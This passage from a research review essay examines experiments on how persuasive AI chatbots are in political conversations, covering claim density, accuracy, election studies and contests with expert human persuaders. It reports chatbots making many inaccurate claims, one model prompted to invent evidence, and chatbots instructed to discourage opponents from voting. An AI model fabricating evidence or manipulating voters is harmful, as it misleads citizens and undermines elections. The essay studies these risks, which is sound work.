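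| Strategy | Claims per conversation | Predicted difference from basic | Actual difference from basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.8 | +5.2 | +2.8 |
| Debate | 12.8 | +2.5 | +1.2 |
| Mixed | 12.4 | +2.4 | +1.9 |
| Social norms | 12.0 | +2.3 | −0.9 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | −0.6 | −3.5 |
| Moral reframing | 2.1 | −0.7 | −1.8 |

Every prediction is too high, partly because the basic prompt was more persuasive than expected from its few claims. Models with the social norms prompt made nearly three times as many claims as models with the basic prompt but persuaded people slightly less, so the kind of claim seems to matter as well as the number. Perhaps hearing that the neighbours support a policy is less convincing than hearing that the policy works.

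The gain from reward modelling is also hard to explain by the number of claims. Reward modelling added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models, which at 0.30 points per claim comes to about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32 points. Unless the claims it favoured were much more persuasive than average, most of the gain must have come from something else.

There are more basic problems with reading the slope as cause and effect. The correlation rests on only eight strategies, repeated over four sets of conversations, and its 95% interval runs from 0.09 (almost no relationship) to 0.99 (an almost perfect one). The researchers also assigned strategies at random, but not the number of claims. A prompt that produces more claims can also change a reply's length, tone and apparent confidence, any of which could make it more persuasive. A cleaner experiment would keep the model and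 strategy the same and randomly set the number of claims to, say, 5 or 20.

Still, other evidence gives the idea some support. Across strategies, persuasion correlated even more strongly with participants' agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot" (0.90) than with the number of claims. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people whose minds have changed may be more inclined to say they learned something. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the number of claims also predicted which human persuaders did better, and it was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words, which makes length a less likely explanation. This also suggests one reason why models have an advantage, since they can produce facts faster than any human expert.

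The experiment did not establish why more claims go with more persuasion. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener. Listeners might also take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation includes exploiting predictable errors of judgement, and this last possibility comes uncomfortably close to that, even if the chatbot makes no appeal to emotion.

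Information density probably does matter, then, but I'd put little weight on the exact figure of 0.30.

Newer models may also make more claims without any special prompt. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment that reused the persuasion prompt and 60 of the issues with a more recent model. That model made 2.01 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.70 in the British experiments. The newer model is the most obvious explanation for the difference, though the studies were not a controlled comparison.

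### More claims, less accuracy

To check whether the claims were true, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract all 466,769 of them and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each one from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The average rating was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for accuracy.

Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages for comparison. Their averaged scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's, higher than their correlation with each other (0.67). The automatic ratings therefore look reasonable for this sample, but its messages all came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of the more accurate models. It is less certain how well the method works on models that made far more claims. Rating claims one at a time also misses selective omission. A chatbot that described two towns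 where a car-free high street succeeded, and left out the one where it failed, could get full marks.

The information prompt made every model in the third experiment more persuasive and less accurate. In this table, the first number in each cell is for all the other prompts together and the second is for the information prompt:

| Model | Claims per conversation | Share of claims accurate | Persuasion effect (points) |
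|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

Grok-3 made the most claims and got more than half of them wrong under the information prompt. GPT-4.5 made far fewer claims but persuaded people more, which is another sign that counting claims isn't enough to compare models.

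People can hear more accurate claims even as the percentage of claims that are accurate falls. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, multiplying the averages gives roughly 7 accurate and 2 inaccurate claims per conversation under the other prompts, and 17 accurate and 11 inaccurate ones under the information prompt. The information prompt therefore gave people more than twice as many accurate claims and about five times as many inaccurate ones.

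Other ways of increasing persuasion also reduced accuracy. Reward modelling lowered the share of accurate claims in the open models by 2.2 percentage points, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 12.5 points less accurate than the August 2024 version. The 500 conversations that the researchers' analysis predicted would be most persuasive moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had started out disagreeing. These conversations averaged 22.5 claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across the experiments.

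But more persuasive models aren't always less accurate. Among the open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points without making them less persuasive. The trade-off may therefore have more to do with demanding many facts than with persuasion itself. A model that has to produce 28 claims in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones.

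### Does falsehood itself persuade?

False claims could have helped make these chatbots persuasive, since a chatbot can invent a striking statistic to suit its argument. Or they could be a by-product of making more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, based on two tests.

In the first, they told Llama 3.1 405B to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. It was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary information prompt. Its estimated effect was 0.73 points lower, with an interval from −1.74 to 0.28, so the instruction is unlikely to have helped by more than a fraction of a point. However, the share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Participants in the two groups received almost the same amount of false information, so the comparison can't show much about how false information affects persuasion.

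The other test compared all the combinations of model, training and prompt. In every experiment, combinations that made more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. In the third experiment, each claim was associated with a gain of 0.31 points, but each inaccurate claim was also associated with a loss of 0.30. Taken literally, these figures mean that an accurate claim adds 0.31 points and an inaccurate one adds about 0.01.

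I wouldn't take this result literally. In the first set of conversations, the same calculation implies that each false claim reduced persuasion by more than 2 points, which is hard to believe. More likely, the smallest models made a lot of errors and were also less persuasive for other reasons, such as clumsy writing. Differences between models could be distorting the result in the third experiment too.

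*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also reports contrary evidence. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, as one would expect if false claims persuade people too. Neither study randomly assigned false claims, so neither can settle the question.

The by-product explanation still seems more plausible to me, because nothing in these experiments shows that a chatbot is more persuasive when it is less accurate but makes the same number of claims. People may well have believed the false claims, since they had little chance to check them during a nine-minute conversation and a false statistic looks much like a true one. A campaign could also mislead voters without meaning to, since the information prompt never asked for anything false. To find out how much the falsehoods contribute, researchers would need to randomly assign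 people to see true or false versions of the same claims.

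## Experiments during elections and with newer models

Participants in the British experiment had probably never thought much about many of its 707 issues. Opinions of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump should be harder to change, and Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change them in the run-up to an election.

In late August and early September 2024, 2,306 Americans rated their candidate preference on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). Each then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two, chosen at random. Before the conversation, participants named either the policy or the personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate, and the chatbot built its case around the answer. It was told to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and was given the participant's preferred candidate and the strength of that preference. After three exchanges, which took about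 eight minutes, participants rated their preference again.

The researchers ran similar experiments before two national elections in 2025. In Canada, the chatbots argued for the Liberal leader Mark Carney or the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, they argued for the centrist-liberal Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki, the candidate of the right-wing Law and Justice party. The table gives the difference between people who talked with one candidate's chatbot and those who talked with the other's. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard fact-based prompt.

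| | Participants | Candidate preference (points on the scale) | Would vote for Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski (percentage points) | Would vote for Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 6.3 |

None of these three experiments had a neutral control group, so their results aren't persuasion effects in the sense used for the British study. If the two American chatbots were equally effective, each moved people by only about 1.4 points compared with no political conversation. That 1.4-point estimate is the appropriate one to compare with the effect of an advertisement tested against an unrelated video.

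The researchers suggest that the effect was so much smaller in the United States because Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, or because people are harder to persuade in a two-party contest. Their prompt may also have reduced the effect. It told the American chatbots to win over the other side's supporters and also to make them less likely to vote, which could have muddled the message. The researchers dropped the second instruction in Canada, so both the country and the prompt changed, and the experiments can't separate the two explanations.

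In the American experiment, the gap between the two chatbots also varied by topic, working out at roughly 3.8 points when they talked about policy and 1.9 when they talked about personal qualities.

It is not entirely clear what participants expected. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025), a press release, says they knew that the AI would try to persuade them. But the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' comments and the researchers' replies, quotes an introduction telling them that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. Participants must have quickly realised which side the chatbot was on, but they may have given its first arguments more credit than they would have given a campaign's chatbot.

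### A less familiar question

In the week before the 2024 election, the same team also tested chatbots on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic drugs. The 501 participants rated their support from 0 to 100. This experiment did have a control group for people with strong views. Among strong opponents, a chatbot that argued for legalisation raised support by 14.8 points (95% interval 6.0 to 23.7). Among strong supporters, one that argued against it lowered support by 5.6 points (2.3 to 8.9). The difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests the researchers had run, and there were only 99 strong opponents.

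Among the 193 people with less extreme views, the gap between the chatbot arguing for the measure and the one arguing against it was 22.7 points, about eight times the gap between the Harris and Trump chatbots. The conversations also shifted this group's attitudes to legalising drugs in general, though by less (a gap of 8.9 points). Attitudes to legalising cannabis hardly moved in any of the three groups. The conversations weren't about cannabis, and most people in Massachusetts had presumably had years to make up their minds about it.

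### Turnout and stated votes

A campaign can gain votes by changing people's preferences or by getting its existing supporters to the polls. The American chatbots had small effects on both preferences and supporters' stated likelihood of voting. Trump supporters who talked with the Trump chatbot rated their chance of voting 2.2 points higher than those who talked with the Harris chatbot. Among Harris supporters, the difference was 2.1 points in favor of the Harris chatbot. Most of the effect came from people who had not already said they were certain to vote. In that group, the difference was 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters.

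Neither chatbot detectably lowered the other side's intention to vote, despite the instruction to discourage opponents. In Canada, the chatbots had no reliable effect on turnout. In Poland, only Trzaskowski's supporters became more likely to say they would vote.

Stated votes changed in all three countries. This addresses one referee's concern that the average shift might come from people whose support for a candidate fell from 100 to 98, which would not lose the candidate any votes. But participants were only asked how they would vote if the election were held that day. The researchers did not measure real votes, and they told participants the study's purpose before election day to avoid influencing the result.

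### Did the effect last a month?

Eighty-four percent of the American participants answered the questions again 30 to 63 days later. Lin and colleagues report that slightly more than a third of the effect remained. News coverage has often repeated this figure, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears.

When the researchers compared the two groups again at the follow-up, the gap in candidate preference had shrunk to 26% of its original size, or about 0.7 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The gap in stated votes for Harris persisted at 3.0 percentage points (interval 0.4 to 5.5), but the gap in stated votes for Trump fell to 0.04 points.

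The figure of a third comes from a different calculation, which the researchers planned in advance because it can detect smaller effects. They checked whether the people whose answers changed most during the conversation still showed a change a month later. On average, each point of immediate change was associated with 0.34 points of change at the follow-up.

People rarely give the same answer twice on a 100-point scale, even when their opinion hasn't changed. Suppose a voter's opinion stays at 60, but she answers 55 before the conversation, 61 just afterwards and 60 a month later. The chatbot hasn't changed her mind, but the calculation gives a shift of 6 points, of which 5 have lasted. The researchers adjusted for the first answer, but this doesn't remove the error, because two imprecise answers predict the third better than one does, even if nobody has changed their mind. They checked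 their method with simulations, but these assumed that people's answers before and just after the conversation were exact.

So the American experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasted. The British follow-up is better evidence that some persuasion lasts for a month, because the effects there were large enough to compare the groups directly.

### Twenty-seven strategies and a ban on facts

To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, the researchers scored the conversations for 27 strategies. They took 15 from a published review of political persuasion, leaving out those that concerned the messenger, a particular issue or how a message was produced. They then asked o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, how it would approach the task, and kept 16 of its 18 suggestions. Four strategies appeared on both lists. The final set includes citing evidence, telling stories, name-calling and stirring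 up anger.

Vargiu and Nai, who refereed the paper before writing a commentary on it, report that supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of successful persuasion. Appeals to emotion and explicit calls to vote were rarer and less persuasive. As referees, they objected that the paper's list of strategies mixes the content of a message with its style, since a chatbot can answer an objection politely or rudely. They also asked whether it was surprising that the chatbots were polite and factual, given that the prompt had told them to be.

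Another referee had a more basic complaint, that counting strategies shows only which ones went along with persuasion. The first version of the paper covered only the American experiments, and its evidence suggested that personalised replies were an important ingredient. The researchers responded by adding the Canadian and Polish experiments, in which they took away one ingredient at a time:

| What the prompt changed | Canada: gap between the two chatbots | Poland: gap between the two chatbots |
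|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard prompt) | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| No facts or evidence | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| No personalisation | not tested | 8.4 |
| No advice on how to persuade | not tested | 8.1 |

Banning facts reduced the gap by 59% in Canada and 78% in Poland. The other two changes made no reliable difference. The personalisation result shows why the referee's complaint mattered, because responding to people's specific concerns had strongly predicted persuasion in the United States. Either personalisation works only there, or the correlation was misleading. For example, people who were open to persuasion may have said more about their concerns and given the chatbot more to respond to.

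The bottom row shows that chatbots prompted simply to persuade used much the same strategies as the standard ones, but told fewer stories.

The prompt that banned facts, however, also prohibited rationality, critical thinking and counterevidence, which one referee called "extremely lobotomizing". In a sample reply from Canada, the chatbot compares Carney to a captain steering through turbulent waters and a skilled gardener tending the economy, but never mentions anything he has done or plans to do. The experiment therefore shows that a specific, reasoned case is much more persuasive than a string of metaphors, but not whether the statistics, the reasoning or just the mention of actual policies made the difference.

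In Poland, the chatbot that argued for Nawrocki without facts seemed to backfire, as his own supporters moved 3.3 points towards his opponent. However, this compares the same people before and after the conversation, and many had started near the top of the scale, where imprecise answers can only go down.

The researchers see their results as evidence against theories of politically motivated reasoning, which hold that people dismiss facts that don't suit their side. The chatbots changed the views of a candidate's opponents more than those of supporters. Much of that difference is unavoidable, since most supporters could hardly become more supportive. But opponents did change their views, and did so more when the chatbot could use facts, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of those theories.

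### The accuracy gap between left and right

The researchers had a model from the AI search company Perplexity rate the chatbots' statements from 0 (inaccurate) to 100 (accurate). Most statements were accurate, but chatbots arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. For the American election, this difference also appeared when the researchers generated opening messages with 12 different models.

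Some low ratings reflect clear mistakes. One chatbot said that Harris supported Medicare for All, a plan for universal government health insurance, and got 25 out of 100 because she had dropped the idea. Other ratings are harder to defend. The Perplexity model gave 0 to a passage praising Harris's transparency, mostly because it was subjective and one-sided. It gave 20 to a prediction that Trump's emphasis on growth "could" lead to support for cleaner technology. One referee asked whether anyone can fact-check praise for a candidate's competence. These examples suggest that the scores penalize bias as well as falsehood.

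A rater that counts one-sidedness as error could produce a gap between left and right if it rates right-wing opinions as more one-sided. Testing more chatbots with the same rater wouldn't reveal this. The researchers also had a politically balanced group of people check a sample of statements, which is a better safeguard.

If the gap is real, its cause is uncertain. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion exploits imbalances in what the models "know". The models' training text might contain more false claims in support of right-wing candidates, or these particular candidates might have been harder to defend accurately on the topics participants chose. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

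The extra errors did not make the chatbots more persuasive. The Trump chatbot was, if anything, slightly less effective than the Harris one, and conversations about policy were more accurate and more persuasive than conversations about character. David Rand, a senior author, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The researchers were more careful in their replies to the referees, where they pointed out that they had not controlled how accurate each conversation was, so a chatbot's errors could be related to other things that made it less persuasive.

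The numerical data are public, but the researchers release the conversations only on request, because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. This precaution is reasonable, but it makes the coding of strategies and the fact-checks the hardest parts of the paper to verify.

### Chatbots against campaign videos

Lin and colleagues compared their results with the effects of political advertisements in earlier studies. This comparison could mislead because the participants, questions and circumstances all differed. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le tested language models and political advertisements in the same experiment. They also used newer models, although companies have since replaced these too.

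Their first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 American participants and covered two issues. On immigration, the chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. On pay, they argued against raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Some participants in the immigration group instead watched a 30-to-60-second campaign video, and a control group watched something unrelated.

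The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker because the video on that issue failed to load. The researchers instead used the result for a similar video from an earlier study, reweighted to match the new participants. The reweighting lowered the estimate from 9.7 to 5.9 percentage points.

The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of people who took the side the chatbot or video argued for. The last two columns combine both issues.

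| | Immigration | Minimum wage | Told only to persuade | Told to use many facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Campaign video | 13.5 | 5.9 | | |

On immigration, the chatbots together moved 20.3% of people to the side they argued for, 1.5 times as many as the video did. An earlier experiment with Claude 3.5 had found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion. The researchers conclude that newer models are now more persuasive than campaign advertisements.

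The comparison is fair in that both groups came from the same pool and answered the same question, but the chatbots had more time. The typical conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot, which take a few minutes to read, while a video of under a minute can hold perhaps a quarter as many. A campaign can use the result to estimate what it would gain from one conversation instead of one viewing, if it could get people to have the conversation, but the result doesn't show that a chatbot is more persuasive per minute.

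The video's 13.5-point effect is far larger than Vargiu and Nai's estimate of how much political advertising changes votes. Votes for candidates are harder to change than opinions on tuition fees, but part of the difference must come from the survey, where people watch the whole video and give their opinion straight afterwards. The chatbots were tested under the same favourable conditions, so their effects may also be smaller outside the survey.

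Claude came first on both issues, but the differences between neighbouring models could be due to chance. Only the gap between the top and bottom of the table is reasonably clear. In every conversation in the first experiment, the model argued the side it was given. Both positions are mainstream, so this is little evidence of whether the models would argue for something extreme, but none of the four companies had trained its model to refuse ordinary political persuasion.

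The researchers ran a second experiment in November 2025, with 6,157 people and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. This time the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view, so each issue had chatbots on both sides. Across both experiments, with 19,145 participants in total, the Claude models were again the most persuasive and Grok the least.

### Why asking for more facts did not always help

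The information prompt was the best of the eight strategies in Britain, but the same prompt showed no overall benefit in the American experiment. The gains for Claude, Gemini and Grok in the first experiment were all under 2 percentage points and could be due to chance. The loss of 4.4 points for GPT-4.1 is much less likely to be due to chance. From both experiments together, the researchers conclude that the prompt helped Claude and Grok but substantially hurt GPT.

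The researchers assigned models at random and found that the effect depends on the model. Differences in wording can't explain the results, at least in the first experiment. Several other explanations fit, but nobody has tested them.

One possible explanation is that newer models already use so many facts that asking for more adds little. This would explain the small gains, but not why GPT-4.1 became less persuasive. GPT-4.1 also came out at about the same time as the newest models in the British study, and the information prompt made all of those more persuasive.

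The choice of issues is another possible explanation. Americans have heard arguments about immigration and the minimum wage for years, whereas many of the British issues were obscure. A new fact probably has more effect on people who know little about an issue. The contrast between psychedelics and presidential candidates is consistent with this.

The choice of measure could also matter. The British study averaged points on a scale, while the American figures count people who ended up in favour, so a chatbot that moved many people slightly would do worse on the American measure. This may have affected GPT-4.1, which trailed Gemini by 2.4 points on the minimum wage in the table but was nearly level with it on the full five-point scale.

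Finally, GPT-4.1 may have followed the instruction badly, for instance by burying its argument under a list of statistics. Reading the conversations would help to settle this. Researchers usually score transcripts against a list of strategies they have drawn up beforehand. Chen, Kalla and Le object to this method, which would miss a chatbot's habit of conceding one point before pressing another if that strategy were not on the list. They instead use a language model to identify strategies from the transcripts, then assess how effective those strategies are.

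This approach should be better at noticing what a new model does differently, but it has the same weakness as the 27 strategies: researchers still don't randomly assign strategies to conversations. Personalisation also looked important in the American transcripts, but no longer did once an experiment removed it. A strategy found this way is best treated as a candidate for the next experiment.

### Tailored messages and conversation

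Personalisation has now failed to make much difference in several designs. The most direct test is by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In May 2024, they had GPT-4 argue against people's views on immigration (1,862 participants) or on how far teachers' own political views belong in the classroom (1,819 participants). GPT-4 did this in one of four ways:

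- It wrote a single generic message.
- It wrote a single message tailored to what the person had said about themselves at the start of the survey.
- It argued its case directly over six turns.
- It held a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from counselling in which the interviewer asks questions that lead people to find their own reasons to change.

The researchers expected persuasion to increase in that order. According to one theory, a message works better when it fits the listener's values and circumstances. According to another, the elaboration likelihood model, people change their minds more, and for longer, when they think hard about an argument. A conversation should make them do that.

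All four approaches changed opinions, by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points on average. Contrary to both predictions, neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message. The experiment could detect differences of about 2 points, so it could have missed a smaller advantage. Argyle and colleagues also checked that the main arguments were similar across the four approaches, so that a tailored message wouldn't be more persuasive merely because it contained a better argument.

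The tailoring result is consistent with the Polish result and with the British experiment, in which personal information added less than half a point. But the conversation result differs from the British one, where talking with a model was about 3 points more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. If that advantage came from the extra material in a longer conversation, it would disappear when the arguments were held constant, as Argyle and colleagues tried to do.

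GPT-4 offered no new information or arguments in the motivational interview, but people still moved closer to the other side's position. This suggests that chatbots can persuade without supplying facts. Perhaps people already knew good reasons for the other side and just needed to be asked for them. The shift didn't generally make them more respectful of those who held that position.

### Opinion after every message

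All these experiments measure opinions only before and after a conversation, so they can't show when opinions changed. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, people discussed statements such as "Social media are making people stupid" with GPT-5 and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. Most of the topics weren't about elections or policy, and the samples were small.

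The researchers grouped 84 people by how their answers changed over time. One group of 44 barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position. The other 40 ended about 44 points closer. Their answers typically jumped toward GPT-5's position early, moved part of the way back and then settled.

The average across all 84 people is about 23 points, which hides this pattern because almost nobody's result was close to it. If political conversations work the same way, an average effect of 10 points could mean that a few people changed their minds a great deal while most ignored the chatbot. That would matter more for an election than everyone shifting slightly.

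The two groups may not reflect a real divide, because the sorting method splits people into groups even when they are spread evenly between the extremes. Asking for a rating after every message could also change the ratings, since people may try to look consistent or feel they ought to respond to each new argument.

The early jump may help explain why adding facts persuades people more in some cases than in others. If people who are open to persuasion mostly move after the first message or two, a long list of statistics later on is likely to change their minds less. But facts may not be the only cause of the early jump. The people who moved a lot had heard more emotional messages, after accounting for their starting opinions. The study did not assign emotion at random, so this doesn't show that emotion moved them.

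The same study also tested whether language models can stand in for human participants, which would make such experiments much cheaper. Ordinary models playing the listener did poorly, scoring about 64 on a 0 to 100 scale of how human their responses looked, compared with 80 for real people.

### How far the case for facts holds

The experiments on factual argument changed different things, so their results conflict less than they appear to. In Canada and Poland, the researchers stopped chatbots from using the facts and reasoning they normally would, and persuasion fell by more than half. In the United States, Chen, Kalla and Le asked chatbots that were already free to use facts to use more, and the benefit was small or negative. The Polish experiment included a version of both tests. Banning facts made the chatbots much less persuasive, but chatbots given detailed instructions to be factual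 were not reliably more persuasive than those given no advice.

Across countries, issues and models, a chatbot that makes a specific, reasoned case is more persuasive than one that can only offer warmth and metaphor. There is good evidence from Britain that more facts mean more persuasion, but this does not hold for every model. Facts also aren't essential, judging by the results of the motivational interviews, and none of these experiments shows that the facts have to be true.

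In both Poland and the United States, a plain instruction to persuade produced most of the effect, and the models used the factual style without being told to. It would therefore be a mistake for anyone trying to limit political persuasion by chatbots to concentrate on elaborate prompts.

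## Contests between AI and skilled human persuaders

Chatbots can move opinion by 10 points or more, but a person might do as well with the same listener and the same 15 minutes. Up to 2025, experiments that compared the two found little difference on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies from 2023 to 2025, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders. AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 0 to 100 scale where opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be half a point, with an interval from about 1 point in favour of people to about 2 points in favour of AI.

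The 12 comparisons differed widely in design, and their results varied by much more than chance would explain. Some tested GPT-3's short messages about vaccination, others tested live conversations with Claude 3.7, and only half were about politics. Hölbling and colleagues found that the model, the format and the subject together accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, with conversations doing better than single messages. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, uses this to explain why newer studies, which test the latest models in live conversation, find AI pulling ahead. The evidence for this explanation is weak. With so many factors and only 12 results, a close fit can arise by accident, as Hölbling and colleagues warn. The same analysis also rated GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is inconsistent with steady improvement.

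### GPT-4 in timed debates

One of the seven studies seemed to show that personal data makes a chatbot much more persuasive, but its researchers have since corrected that result. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4, with four minutes for opening arguments, three for rebuttals and three for conclusions. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

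When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent afterwards were 81% higher than in an ordinary debate between two people (95% interval 26% to 161%). Salvi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, excluding cases where the human and the AI were equally persuasive. In a simpler analysis, the difference was 0.36 points on a five-point scale. Without the personal details, GPT-4 had no clear advantage (odds 22% higher, 95% interval −16% to 77%).

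The original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal details than without them. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, changing the P value for that comparison from 0.04 to 0.07, so the difference could be due to chance. GPT-4 with personal details still beat the human debaters, but the trial no longer conflicts with the larger experiments in which personal data added little.

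The debate format also makes the result hard to apply to ordinary conversation. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal details, people tended to move towards the side they had just argued, which suggests that arguing a case persuades the person arguing it. GPT-4 also wrote less than its human opponents because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, and later evidence suggests that this limit was a serious handicap.

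### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a much larger contest, with 18,978 text conversations involving 6,923 people. Several of the researchers behind the 77,000-person experiment ran it between October 2025 and May 2026. In its three experiments on opinion, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions, and a computer matched them at random with an AI model or, if one was free, a human persuader. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and all had the fact-heavy information prompt.

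The weakest human opponents were ordinary members of Prolific, who had no preparation and could win a £10 bonus. To find better ones, the researchers held a tournament in which 1,154 members competed over four rounds and 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions that every group had to argue. A final group of canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

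The four best persuaders in each skilled group won between £250 and £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned roughly £8 to £10 per conversation, depending on how their persuasiveness compared with the AI's.

| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople (87) | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
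| Professional canvassers (19) | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters (56) | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters (43) | £30 | The same, plus about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters moved opinion about twice as far as the random laypeople, so skill matters. But AI was more persuasive than every human group on all ten issues. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group.

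For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned and studied the AI that had beaten them. They could chat with it, read its instructions and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the listener. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer, and they made about 4.6 fact-checkable claims per conversation, up from about 3. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance (interval −0.5 to 2.5).

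The last two rows of the table make the coaching look even less useful than it was. The 4.1-point lead comes from the coaching experiment alone, while the leads above it pool several experiments. When the researchers compared debaters only with the AI in their own experiment, the lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

The researchers also looked for individuals who could beat the AI, and found none. Their highest estimate for any person was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average in the same analysis. But the average debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, so the statistical model pulls each person's estimate strongly towards the group average, and an exceptional persuader could easily go unnoticed.

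### Holding the AI to human length and speed

The AI's most obvious advantage was that it wrote longer replies and wrote them faster. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether this explained its lead, the researchers added a restricted version of the AI to the coaching experiment. They adjusted its instructions daily to keep its average message length close to the debaters' and delayed its replies by about a minute and a half.

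| | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with unrestricted AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | 37 | |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 12 | −4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.6 | −4.1 |

The restriction eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Because the researchers assigned the restriction at random, it must have caused the drop. But it changed both length and speed, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Someone who waits a minute and a half for three sentences may lose interest.

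Participants' ratings suggest that the lost information mattered more than the wait. Under the restriction, ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 0 to 100 scale, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by 6 to 7 points. The restricted AI also seemed more human, but that evidently didn't make up for the lost information.

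### Better reasoning or more evidence?

The AI lost its lead over the expert debaters when it had to be as brief as they were. If it had won by finding better arguments, it should have kept some of that lead, so the contest gives little reason to think that the models reasoned better than the experts. Without the length limit, the models had room for more evidence. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, although these groups also differed in many other ways.

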